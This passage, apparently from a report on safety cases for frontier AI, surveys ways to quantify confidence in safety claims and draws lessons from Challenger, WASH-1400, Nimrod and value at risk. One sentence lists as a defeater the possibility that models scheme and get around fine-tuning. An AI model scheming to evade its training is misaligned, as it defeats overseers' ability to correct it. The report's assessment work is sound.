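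Few systems fail every time when the argument for their safety is wrong, so the true risk is normally well below this limit. A developer can lower the limit by adding a weaker claim in which it has more confidence. For example, if it is 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, also being 99.9% confident that the risk is below 1 in 100 lowers the limit from about 500 in 10,000 to about 16 in 10,000. In a talk on safety arguments, Strigini (2025) explained why regulators are right to welcome such "backup" claims, even though they would be superfluous if the main claim were certain. For an AI model, the backup claim might be that only a few vetted users have access, so little harm would follow even if the argument about the filters were wrong.

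A record of safe operation can also support a safety claim. Bloomfield and Rushby show that if assessors start out 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, and it then runs for some time without a failure, they can expect it to run for about ten times as long again without a critical failure. This holds only if future use resembles past use, which is much less likely for a frontier model than for a reactor's shutdown system.

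Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 experts to judge a safety function from a nuclear research project. Three had strong doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The main group was about 90% confident that the failure probability was below 1 in 100, yet their average estimate of that probability was 1 in 100. A small chance that a system is very unreliable raises the average a lot, so the figure an expert considers most likely can understate the risk.

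Safety assessors often allow for doubt by claiming less than the evidence suggests. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, doubts about how the software had been developed led assessors to weaken the reliability claim for the reactor's main protection system by a factor of ten. An AI developer could do the same. If its best estimate of a risk is 1 in 10,000 but the assessors are unsure of the argument, it can claim only 1 in 1,000, with more confidence.

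### Twelve methods and nine counterexamples

In a NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve other proposed ways to calculate confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used related theories that separate disbelief from lack of evidence, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the original examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. They found counterexamples for nine methods. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for the test.

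Some methods let good evidence hide bad evidence. In Graydon and Holloway's counterexample to one such method, a safety case covers 21 hazards, and the method calculates support of 0.80 out of 1 for the claim that the system is safe. When they replaced the favorable evidence about one hazard with evidence pointing strongly the other way, the support fell only to 0.77, and the method still rated the argument acceptable. An engineer would want to investigate that hazard before the system was used.

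In the hazard-list counterexample, a system is claimed to be safe because its engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. This depends on the list of hazards being complete. The original example assumes 85% confidence that it is, and the method then gives about 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. Raising confidence in the list to 99.9% gives 90.0%, while cutting it to 0.1%, which means being almost certain that the list is incomplete, still gives 86.4%.

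Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids this result because it multiplies confidence about the listed hazards by confidence in the sideclaim. If the assessors are 90% confident about the two listed hazards, confidence in safety is 76.5% when they are 85% confident in the list and 89.9% when they are 99.9% confident in it. It falls to almost nothing when they almost completely distrust the list. Bloomfield and Rushby would in any case reject such an argument before calculating anything, because nobody could judge the sideclaim true.

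They answer the 21-hazard case similarly. They concede that most methods, including their own new ones, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. But the logical check in Assurance 2.0 comes first, and the weak subclaim would fail it. They also reject the objection that splitting one subclaim into several can raise the total, which they consider contrived.

The reply about the hazard list is convincing. The other reply works only if reviewers catch the weak subclaim, so the protection comes from the review, not the formula. For frontier AI, the claim that the list of serious hazards is complete is unresolved, so a developer that follows the method properly can calculate confidence only in a claim limited to the hazards it has named.

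Avoiding known counterexamples also does not show that a method is accurate. Graydon and Holloway wanted evidence that different assessors get similar answers from the same argument, that acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. For the twelve methods, they found one experiment, with 31 master's students, and one survey, in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby support their revision with derivations and worked examples, which do not provide any of these three kinds of evidence. Collecting an accident record would take years in any industry, and frontier developers have too few comparable systems to start one.

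Graydon and Holloway also noticed that few of the methods came with a rule for deciding what to do with the result. This gap is easier for a board to fill. If assessors report 80% confidence, a director cannot tell whether that is enough unless the board has already decided how much it needs.

### Asking fifty copies of a language model

The formulas require probabilities as inputs, but for many claims there is no data to estimate them from. For example, nobody has a record of how often AI companies follow their own shutdown procedures when a product is making money. Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate such probabilities with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They lacked the access and time to consult human experts, so they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

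The researchers gave each instance one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and asked it for a probability. If the answers had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points or more, they sent the instances the group's results and asked again, for up to five rounds. They then averaged the answers, giving more weight to instances whose estimates had changed least between rounds.

The test of the procedure used 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions appeared online after the model's training data ended, and their outcomes were known by the time of the study. The model panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it rates as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

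This result is promising, but calibration is only part of good forecasting. Someone who answered "50%" to every question would be perfectly calibrated if half the events happened, but their forecasts would be useless. The panel did give less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters. The questions were also about general events, so success on them does not show that the panel can judge flaws in a safety case.

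Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely it was that eight defeaters in the cyber misuse case would be sustained. The panel put seven of them between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, the possibility that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, at 19%. The answers varied by about 4 to 7 points when the team repeated the whole procedure ten times, so most of the differences between the seven are too small to help decide which to investigate first.

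Barrett and colleagues value the consistency of a model panel's estimates because outsiders can reproduce them, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. Fifty instances of one model share its training and blind spots, whatever roles they play, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 separately trained experts. A newer model would probably forecast better, but its instances would also share blind spots. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts for now, perhaps with help from models. A developer that uses a model panel should say so beside the number, since a director who reads "expert estimate" will assume the experts were people.

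### Why practitioners distrust the numbers

Practitioners who build safety cases mostly do not calculate their confidence in them. Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber interviewed 19 practitioners, who had an average of 16 years' experience, for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent experts. Barrett and colleagues count 13 who had negative views of quantitative methods, one who had a positive view, and five who had no opinion or an unclear one. Some doubted that qualitative evidence could be reduced to a single figure, and others did not trust the results. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could supply useful probabilities.

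The interviewers recruited participants from their own professional networks, and at most two participants mentioned using any one of the main quantitative methods. The interviews therefore show that experienced engineers remain unconvinced by these methods, but they don't show that engineers tried the methods and found that they failed.

*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative to probabilities, in which assessors rate each claim as true, false or uncertain. They may call a claim true or false only if the evidence points clearly in one direction, has an uncontroversial interpretation, comes from a trusted source and rests on sound methods. If they are not sure of a sideclaim, the claim above it is uncertain, however good the other evidence is.

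Hafver and colleagues apply this approach to a tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The tool matches human experts on a set of test images, but experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure itself. Nobody has resolved that doubt, so the claim that the tool is as good as a physical inspection remains uncertain. A probability such as 85% could have hidden this doubt. They have not yet tested the approach on a real case, and it cannot distinguish a trivial uncertainty from a serious one. It would still suit most claims about frontier AI better than a calculated percentage, because it does not require assessors to invent figures.

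### When a number is worth giving

Numbers are most useful for comparing options. In the seven-day example, suppose better monitoring would raise the 60% estimate for detection to 85%, while a more convincing drill would raise the 80% estimate for the shutdown to 90%. Because the estimates are multiplied together, better monitoring would make the total about 42% higher and the drill would make it about 12% higher, whatever the other estimates are. A team can therefore choose the better investment even if it does not trust the total. Barrett and colleagues similarly conclude that the calculations are useful for comparisons and "what if" questions but do not provide a trustworthy figure for the whole case.

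A number for a single claim is worth giving to a board when it is based on something countable. If a filter blocked 299 of 300 attacks in a test, directors should see those figures, along with how the testers chose the attacks. A statement such as "We are 97% confident that nobody will find a way around the filter" is much less useful unless the assessors can explain why they chose 97% rather than 90%.

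The formula for doubt about the argument is worth using whenever a developer claims a very small risk. Even an inaccurate result can be informative. If a developer claims a risk of 1 in 1 million, directors can ask whether it is more than 99% sure of its argument and what would happen if the argument were wrong. If nobody can answer the second question, the 2007 limit shows how little assurance the small number provides.

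Assessors should not calculate a confidence level for a claim that has an open defeater (an unresolved doubt about the claim), unless they have shown that the doubt is negligible. Barrett and colleagues note that any probability for such a claim is meaningless until someone resolves the doubt, so their own 17% is only an illustration. The board should see the label "unresolved" and a description of the missing evidence, rather than a figure such as 70%, which would suggest that the assessors had weighed the doubt and found it tolerable.

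If a developer reports a combined figure, it should give the range that results from different reasonable assumptions about dependence, and name the people who supplied the inputs. The board should set the confidence it requires before it sees the result. If it requires 90% and the range runs from 75% to 97%, the calculation does not show whether the requirement is met, and the developer needs better evidence about whether its safeguards or tests could fail together.

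## Stating what share of the risk is unresolved

A director who hears that "20% of the safety case is unresolved" should ask what the 20% is a share of. It could be the claims, the listed doubts, the assessors' concern or the harm they expect. These four figures can differ widely for the same model.

A hypothetical safety case has five supporting claims, one for each of five threats. The team has argued for four of them but has not resolved the fifth, that the model would not help anyone start an epidemic, so 20% of the claims are unresolved. The team has also settled 38 of the 40 defeaters it listed, leaving 5% of them unresolved. But the assessors assign 45% of their concern to epidemics, because an epidemic would do so much damage.

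The expected loss from a threat is its probability multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose the other four threats together have an expected loss of $2 million a year, and an epidemic would cost $200 billion. A 1 in 10,000 chance per year of the model contributing to an epidemic would add $20 million, or 91% of the total, while a 1 in 1 million chance would add $200,000, or 9%.

| Share of | Unresolved in this case | What a director can learn from it | What it leaves out |
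|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20% | How much of the argument the staff have finished | How much each claim matters |
| Listed defeaters | 5% | How much known investigation remains | The importance of each doubt, and any doubt nobody listed |
| Risk weights | 45% | Where the assessors think the danger lies | The size of the total risk, and whether the assessors are right |
| Expected harm | 9% to 91% | How much harm could depend on the gap | A reliable figure, because nobody knows the probability |

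Whichever figure the developer reports, the top claim is unresolved, because it depends on all five supporting claims.

### Counting defeaters

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, proposed that confidence in a claim should grow as people eliminate reasons to doubt it, called "defeaters". If a team has listed *n* defeaters and eliminated *i* of them, its confidence is *i*/*n*, which they call a "Baconian probability" because the idea goes back to the philosopher Francis Bacon.

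Their main example is a small program made of four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an error so blatant that the block fails every time it runs. One successful test runs three of the four blocks. They list eight doubts:

- Four doubts are that a particular block contains such an error. The test eliminates three of them.
- One doubt is that a successful run might not prove a block free of such errors. A short logical proof eliminates it.
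- Three doubts concern the evidence. The standard for passing the test may be wrong, the results may come from another version of the program, or the record of which blocks ran may be inaccurate. Nobody has investigated these.

The score is therefore 4/8. Goodenough and colleagues warn against reading this as 50% or simplifying it to 1/2, because 4/8 leaves four doubts open and 1/2 leaves one. A score of 0/8 would mean that the team had not yet eliminated any doubts, not that the claim was false.

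The score also has little to do with how likely the claim is to be true. If each of the four blocks has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a blatant error, the program has a 99.6% chance of containing none before anyone tests it. The test raises this chance to 99.9%, but it raises the score for the four block errors from 0/4 to 3/4.

Doubts also differ in importance, as Goodenough and colleagues acknowledged. In *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, Graydon (2016) gives the example of two doubts about a software test, that the testers used the wrong version of the software and that random memory errors corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. Eliminating either doubt gives the same score of 1/2, though the first is a serious possibility and the second is almost absurd.

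The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who formalized Bacon's idea, had avoided this problem by using the numbers only as ranks. He ordered the tests for a given kind of hypothesis by importance, and each test included all the earlier ones, so a hypothesis that passed four tests always had better support than one that passed three. Goodenough and colleagues dropped the ordering and added the counts together. Graydon objects that a weaker argument can then get a higher score.

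Goodenough and colleagues had already argued, in papers from 2013 and 2015, that developers would not list trivial doubts just to improve their scores. They also advised looking at how many doubts remain, not at the fraction eliminated. Graydon answers that two honest analysts can still divide the same doubts differently. In an example from the 2012 report, the test that scores 3/4 when the team counts blocks scores 1/2 when it counts paths through the program. One doubt remains either way, so the advice to look at what remains is sound, but a director still has to read the remaining doubts to find out whether they are serious.

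Doubts that nobody has listed are a bigger problem. Goodenough and colleagues concede that no team can identify every defeater. If the team in their example thought of a ninth defeater, its score would fall from 4/8 to 4/9, although it would now understand the program better. A team that stopped searching at eight could reach 8/8, which Goodenough and colleagues call "total (Baconian) confidence". A board that rewarded high scores would therefore give its staff a reason to stop looking for defeaters.

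If two teams search for defeaters separately, the overlap between their findings can give a rough idea of how many both have missed. Suppose the first team finds 20 and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's defeaters, so its 15 may also be about half of all there are. That suggests a total of 30, of which the teams have found 25. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The estimate will usually be too low, because both teams are likely to miss defeaters that are hard to think of. It also cannot account for a threat that neither team has imagined.

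### Weighting claims by risk

Risk weights deal with unequal importance directly. Assessors divide their total concern among the parts of the case, so that the weights add up to 100%, and then take a weighted average of their confidence in each part:

**confidence = (weight 1 × confidence 1) + (weight 2 × confidence 2) + …**

Bloomfield and Rushby use an example with two hazards. The assessors put 60% of the risk on the first hazard alone, 30% on the second alone and 10% on other cases, such as both occurring together. Their confidence in the three corresponding claims is 90%, 95% and 80%:

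0.60 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.905, or 90.5%

They then multiply by their 99% confidence in the sideclaim that the three parts are separate and cover everything, which gives 89.6%.

The calculation can help staff decide where to work next. Before the sideclaim is included, 9.5 percentage points of doubt remain. The first hazard accounts for 6 of them, the second for 1.5 and the other cases for 2. The assessors are least confident about the other cases, but more evidence about the first hazard could remove three times as much doubt.

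These 9.5 points measure doubt, which can remain even when all three claims have been argued, so they are not the unresolved share. If the third claim were unresolved, the unresolved share would be its full weight of 10%, and the assessors should not have given it a confidence of 80%. They could say only that confidence in the whole is between 82.5%, if the third claim is false, and 92.5%, if it is true.

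If the third claim proved false, the formula would still give 82.5%. That is a reasonable measure of how much concern the evidence has removed, but a director could easily mistake it for an 82.5% chance that the system is safe, even though one of its hazards is known to be uncontrolled.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the third part could stand for "everything else", which for a frontier AI model would include dangers nobody has thought of. Any weight given to those dangers is a guess, so a developer should describe its figure as a share of the risk from *named* threats and report the unknown ones alongside it without a percentage.

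Even for named threats, the weights are opinions. Graydon and Holloway found that whenever a paper they reviewed gave weights for a list of hazards, the weights were equal, even though some hazards cause accidents more often or do more damage. If three assessors put 30%, 45% and 60% of their concern on epidemics, the report to the board should give the range of 30% to 60%, because an average of 45% would hide the disagreement. The assessors should set the weights before the test results arrive, because afterwards they may be tempted to reduce the weight of a claim they have failed to settle.

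### How splitting a claim shrinks the unresolved share

Suppose a case has two equally weighted claims, one with 95% confidence and one with 50%. The average confidence is 72.5%. If the team splits the first claim into ten smaller ones, each with 95% confidence, and again weights all the claims equally, the average rises to 90.9%. The team has learned nothing new about the system, but the weight of the doubtful claim has fallen from one half to one eleventh. If that claim were unresolved, the unresolved share would have fallen from 50% to 9%.

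Merging claims can have the opposite effect. In Graydon and Holloway's case with 21 hazards, support for the safety claim stayed at 0.77 despite the bad evidence about one hazard. When they relabeled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, support fell to 0.08 and the verdict changed from acceptable to unacceptable, even though the system and the evidence were the same.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the splitting example contrived. They argue that a case usually divides naturally into parts, and that where the team can choose the division, the team's confidence in each part will change with it. If the team splits a test campaign into ten, for instance, each tenth provides weaker evidence than the whole campaign.

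This reply is only partly convincing. To keep the average at 72.5%, confidence in each of the ten claims would have to fall from 95% to about 75%, and it might not fall that far. Confidence can even rise, because a narrower claim is easier to establish. If the original claim required all ten parts to be true, and the parts are independent, 95% confidence in the whole implies about 99.5% in each part, which would bring the average to 95%.

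A simpler remedy is to divide the original claim's weight among its parts. Each of the ten parts then gets 5% instead of 9%, and the average stays at 72.5%. Plain counts of claims have no weights to divide, so a developer that reports them should keep the same list from one report to the next and explain any change. It should also count claims at one level only. In the case with five threats, the top claim is also unresolved, so including it would raise the unresolved share from one in five to two in six.

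### Using expected harm without a probability

Expected harm is closest to what directors care about, but the developer has to multiply likelihood by severity for each threat before adding up the results. Graydon and Holloway illustrate this with two imaginary systems that can each fail in four ways, with the same four frequencies and the same four severities. The worst failure is one of the rarest in the first system and the most common in the second. Expected harm is about 1 unit for the first system and 1 million for the second, but a method that summarized frequency and severity separately gave both the same rating.

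When a claim is unresolved, the likelihood of harm is usually unknown, but a developer can still work out how high it would have to be to matter. In the invented case, an epidemic would account for half of the expected harm if the model had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of contributing to one. Directors can then ask whether the evidence rules out a chance that large. If it does not, they should treat the unresolved claim as possibly the largest risk in the case, even though it is only one of five claims.

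### Keeping ignorance apart from disbelief

A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is hardly any. Some methods distinguish the two. The oldest, Dempster–Shafer theory, lets assessors leave part of their belief uncommitted. If they assign 60% to a claim being true and 10% to its being false, the other 30% represents ignorance. Their belief in the claim is 60%, and its "plausibility", the most that the evidence allows, is 90%.

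Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, gives each claim three scores, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, explain how to calculate the scores from *r* pieces of favorable evidence and *s* pieces of unfavorable evidence:

- **belief** = r ÷ (r + s + 2)
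- **disbelief** = s ÷ (r + s + 2)
- **uncertainty** = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

With no evidence, uncertainty is 1. With one piece of evidence on each side, each side scores 0.25 and uncertainty is 0.5. With 99 pieces on each side, each side scores 0.495 and uncertainty is 0.01. If the assessors started out neutral, an ordinary probability would be 50% in all three situations.

Very high belief roughly corresponds to "argued" and very high disbelief to "failed", but uncertainty often doesn't correspond to "unresolved". A claim with 99 pieces of evidence on each side has almost no uncertainty in this sense, yet it is unresolved because nobody has established or refuted it. A claim with a belief of 0.9 can also be unresolved if one serious defeater is open.

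Failure is easier to represent. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, a 2026 paper, describes a method for systems already in use. When a monitored measurement violates its safety threshold, the method can move belief in the related claim to disbelief and leave uncertainty unchanged. This update would suit Anthropic's discovery that its classifiers had not screened the contractor platforms, because the discovery showed that a claim of full coverage was false.

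The status "compensated" depends on a second claim, so none of the three scores corresponds to it. In an example from Herd and colleagues, either of two safety measures is enough to control a hazard. Disbelief that the weaker measure works is 0.30, but disbelief that the hazard is under control is only 0.05, because the other measure may work. A compensated AI claim has the same structure, in which "the model would not give a novice dangerous help" keeps its poor scores, while "no novice will get dangerous help from the model" gains support from the filter. A report should show both claims so that the weakness of the first stays visible. The calculation assumes that the evidence for the two measures is independent, which Herd and colleagues acknowledge is often untrue, for instance when several measurements rely on the same AI model.

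The scores for a top claim can also hide gaps. In the same example, the top claim has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. A director might misread the 0.21 as the share of the claims or of the risk that is unresolved. Some of the uncertainty comes from doubt about the reasoning, so it would still be 0.14 even with perfect evidence. One of the supporting claims has no evidence, but this does not affect the result because another claim supports the same conclusion.

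Bloomfield and Rushby reject these methods for Assurance 2.0. They argue that the methods try to judge a case's logic, doubts and strength all at once, and that the many competing rules for combining evidence show that the theory is unsettled. An example from Lotfi Zadeh supports the second point. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumor. Combining their opinions with Dempster's original rule makes the tumor certain, because it is the only diagnosis neither doctor excludes.

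These are good reasons not to calculate a verdict on a whole case this way, but they matter less if assessors use the three scores only to describe the evidence for a single claim. A director can then see whether more testing could help (an uncertainty of 0.9) or the system probably needs repair (a disbelief of 0.9).

### A rule for reporting shares

A developer that reports an unresolved share should follow four steps:

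1. **Give the verdict on the top claim first.** If that claim is unresolved or failed, no percentage should appear before the board has read so.
2. **Name the denominator.** "Share of the assessors' concern about five named threats" is clear, while "share of the risk" is not. Compensated and failed claims need their own shares, so that nobody can add them to the argued or unresolved ones.
3. **Give a range.** It should cover the weights that different assessors would defend. If the low end would justify a release and the high end would not, the board should hear that too.
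4. **List every unresolved claim**, with its weight and the evidence that would settle it.

In the invented case, the developer could write: "We have not established that deployment is acceptably safe, because we do not know whether the model could help someone start an epidemic. Our assessors attribute 30% to 60% of their concern about the five named threats to this question. We have not established whether other serious threats exist."

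## How numerical risk claims misled decision-makers in other industries

Official inquiries have examined several risk claims that reached decision-makers without the uncertainties behind them. NASA managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000. A US government study calculated how often nuclear reactors would melt down. A contractor delivered a safety case for a British military aircraft with much of its hazard list unfinished. Banks summarized their trading risk in one daily number. Three of these four cases came to light through a disaster, so they can show how a risk claim misleads people, but not how often that happens.

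### Challenger: 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official Rogers Commission report, compares risk estimates inside NASA. Working engineers put the chance of losing the shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean expecting to lose only one shuttle in 300 years of daily launches.

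The engineers' figure fitted the historical record. A range safety officer, whose job was to protect the public during launches, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure on each flight.

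NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no people. In a 1985 safety analysis for missions with plutonium on board, they wrote that the shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried a crew. Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

The officials also said that they relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probability. But most of the engineers who judged the shuttle's main engines were far less confident than the managers:

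| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center, who reported to the managers | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made his own estimate from the engines' record. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of the failures in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of a surprise was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known, unfixed problems.

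Managers could point to 24 shuttle flights without a loss, but this was weak evidence. Even with a risk of 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79%. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about 1 in a million.

The safe flights had also produced warnings. On one flight, hot gas eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment. Officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. A new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam likewise has no safety factor, because the design has already failed.

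The Rogers Commission found that the officials who approved the Challenger launch did not know about the recent O-ring damage or that engineers at the boosters' manufacturer had opposed launching in such cold weather. Managers lower down had placed a formal constraint on launches because of the damage, then waived it for six flights in a row.

A report that sorted claims by status would have helped those officials more than either estimate. The claim that the seals do not erode in flight had failed. The claim that any erosion would be too shallow to matter was unresolved, because nobody understood why the damage varied so much between flights. NASA could not call either claim compensated, because it had decided in December 1982 that it could not count on the second O-ring, behind the first, as a backup.

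### The Reactor Safety Study: too narrow a range

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of reactor accidents to help it advise Congress on a law limiting the nuclear industry's liability. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, one official, Stephen Hanauer, was persuaded of the idea but wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Over three years, sixty people traced thousands of sequences in which equipment and operators might fail, estimated the probability of each failure and combined the estimates.

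The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion per year. Readers of the executive summary learned that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteor to kill 1,000 people. According to notes under the charts, the probabilities could be five times too high or too low.

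Those charts counted only people who would die soon after an accident. A later table gave the delayed effects of a severe accident with a 1 in a million chance per reactor per year. Such an accident could cause 170 cancers a year at first, and most of the cancers would appear over a few decades. The comparison with meteors therefore left out thousands of people who might fall ill.

After Representative Morris Udall complained about the summary, the NRC appointed a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that it had understated the uncertainty. They thought an uncertainty factor of 5 was too small and did not offer a replacement. In an interview for *Nuclear Reactors*,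 an episode of the television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

In one of the study's calculations, the team estimated the chance that three neighboring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail. A single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail 1 time in 1 trillion. If the other two rods also fail in 1% of the cases where one does, all three fail 1 time in 1 million. The team multiplied the last two probabilities and took the square root, which gave 1 in 1 billion. An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times as high.

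Nobody had evidence for preferring one kind of average to the other. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They preferred to give only upper and lower limits when data are this thin, and to carry the uncertainty through to the final result.

In January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement withdrawing the commission's endorsement of the study's executive summary (Hendrie, 1979). The commission also said that it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to send the review to every known recipient of the study, and to attach both the review and the statement to any future copies. AI developers should do the same. When Anthropic retroactively raised its February 2026 risk rating, for example, the correction needed to reach everyone who had relied on the original report.

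Where good failure records existed, the study team could have labeled some of its claims "argued", such as which kinds of accident were likelier. The claim that core melts would occur no more than once in 20,000 reactor-years was unresolved. So was the claim that the study had covered every important accident. The team conceded in the summary that nobody could prove this, but considered a significant omission unlikely. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added as little risk as the team had concluded. In March 1975, seven months before the NRC published the study, a fire started by workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had disabled several safety systems.

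### What the study got right

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators misunderstood the problem and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The study's ranking of dangers was therefore useful even though its overall probability estimate was unreliable. The accident also fitted the study's prediction that a typical core melt would probably kill nobody outside the plant.

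The error in the overall figure is harder to judge. If American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then, the study's estimate implied a 2.5% chance of at least one core melt, and the top of its stated range implied about 12%. This suggests that the estimate was too low, but one accident is not enough to prove it. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defends the study, arguing that it had most likely overstated the risk and that any understatement was by a factor of less than 4. EPRI is the power industry's research institute, so it had an interest in this conclusion. Even if EPRI was right, the study had not shown enough evidence for such a narrow range.

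The NRC kept the method but restricted its use. Under the 1979 instructions, staff could use the study's estimates to compare designs or requirements, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. In 1989 the NRC published a draft of a successor study of five plants, then arranged a peer review because it expected to rely on the results in its policy on severe accidents. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC called for wider use of the method to complement traditional engineering rules.

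The NRC calls the resulting approach "risk-informed". Under guidance it first issued in 1998, a plant owner who wants to change the approved design must show that any increase in calculated risk is small. The owner must also preserve several layers of protection, keep adequate safety margins and monitor the effects.

AI developers have even more reason not to rely on a low risk estimate alone, because they lack the failure records that nuclear engineers have for pumps and valves.

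### Nimrod: the open hazards that the customer did not hear about

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave, a judge who had earlier led the official review of the loss, says in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The pipe dated from about 1969, and later design changes had added to the danger.

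The contractor BAE Systems prepared the first two parts of the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft, and another company, QinetiQ, served as independent adviser. According to *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards had both labels, including H73, the fire hazard from the hot pipe, so the share with at least one label was at least 40% but less than 70%.

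BAE Systems had recorded the gaps, often with only a vague recommendation for further work. But at handover meetings in 2004, it gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job properly and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The team later rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave found plainly wrong. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems accepted "full responsibility" for failings in its work and apologized in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

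Of the four cases, Nimrod is the closest to a frontier AI developer's situation. It shows that labels alone are not enough, because the people who had to approve the work accepted a general assurance despite the labels. Boeing's shareholders later accused the company's directors of doing the same. The customer also could not have learned from the 40% figure whether an open hazard could destroy the aircraft.

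The ministry's team, which was the customer, needed an entry like this on the first page of the report: "H73: leaking fuel could reach a hot pipe and cause a catastrophic fire. Unresolved. We have not properly assessed this hazard or shown that any other safeguard would contain the fire." The team could still have made a bad decision, but they would have known that the work was unfinished.

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to prepare safety cases itself, make them more focused and call them "Risk Cases". In a speech to the *Piper 25* Oil & Gas UK Conference, he said that the Nimrod exercise had produced a lot of paper declaring the aircraft safe but had missed obvious risks. The Military Aviation Authority's safety-case manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, now has a chapter on such pitfalls, with the Nimrod as its example. Boards should not be reassured by the length of an AI risk report either.

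### Value at risk: the losses beyond the limit

Before 2008, large banks summed up their trading risk in a figure called value at risk, or VaR. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $100 million, it expects to lose more than that on only 1 trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. The figure doesn't show how much more. Suppose a trader sells insurance that earns a small premium on 199 days out of 200 and costs the bank $5 billion on the other day. A 99% VaR for this trade alone would show no loss, because the $5 billion loss occurs on fewer than 1 day in 100.

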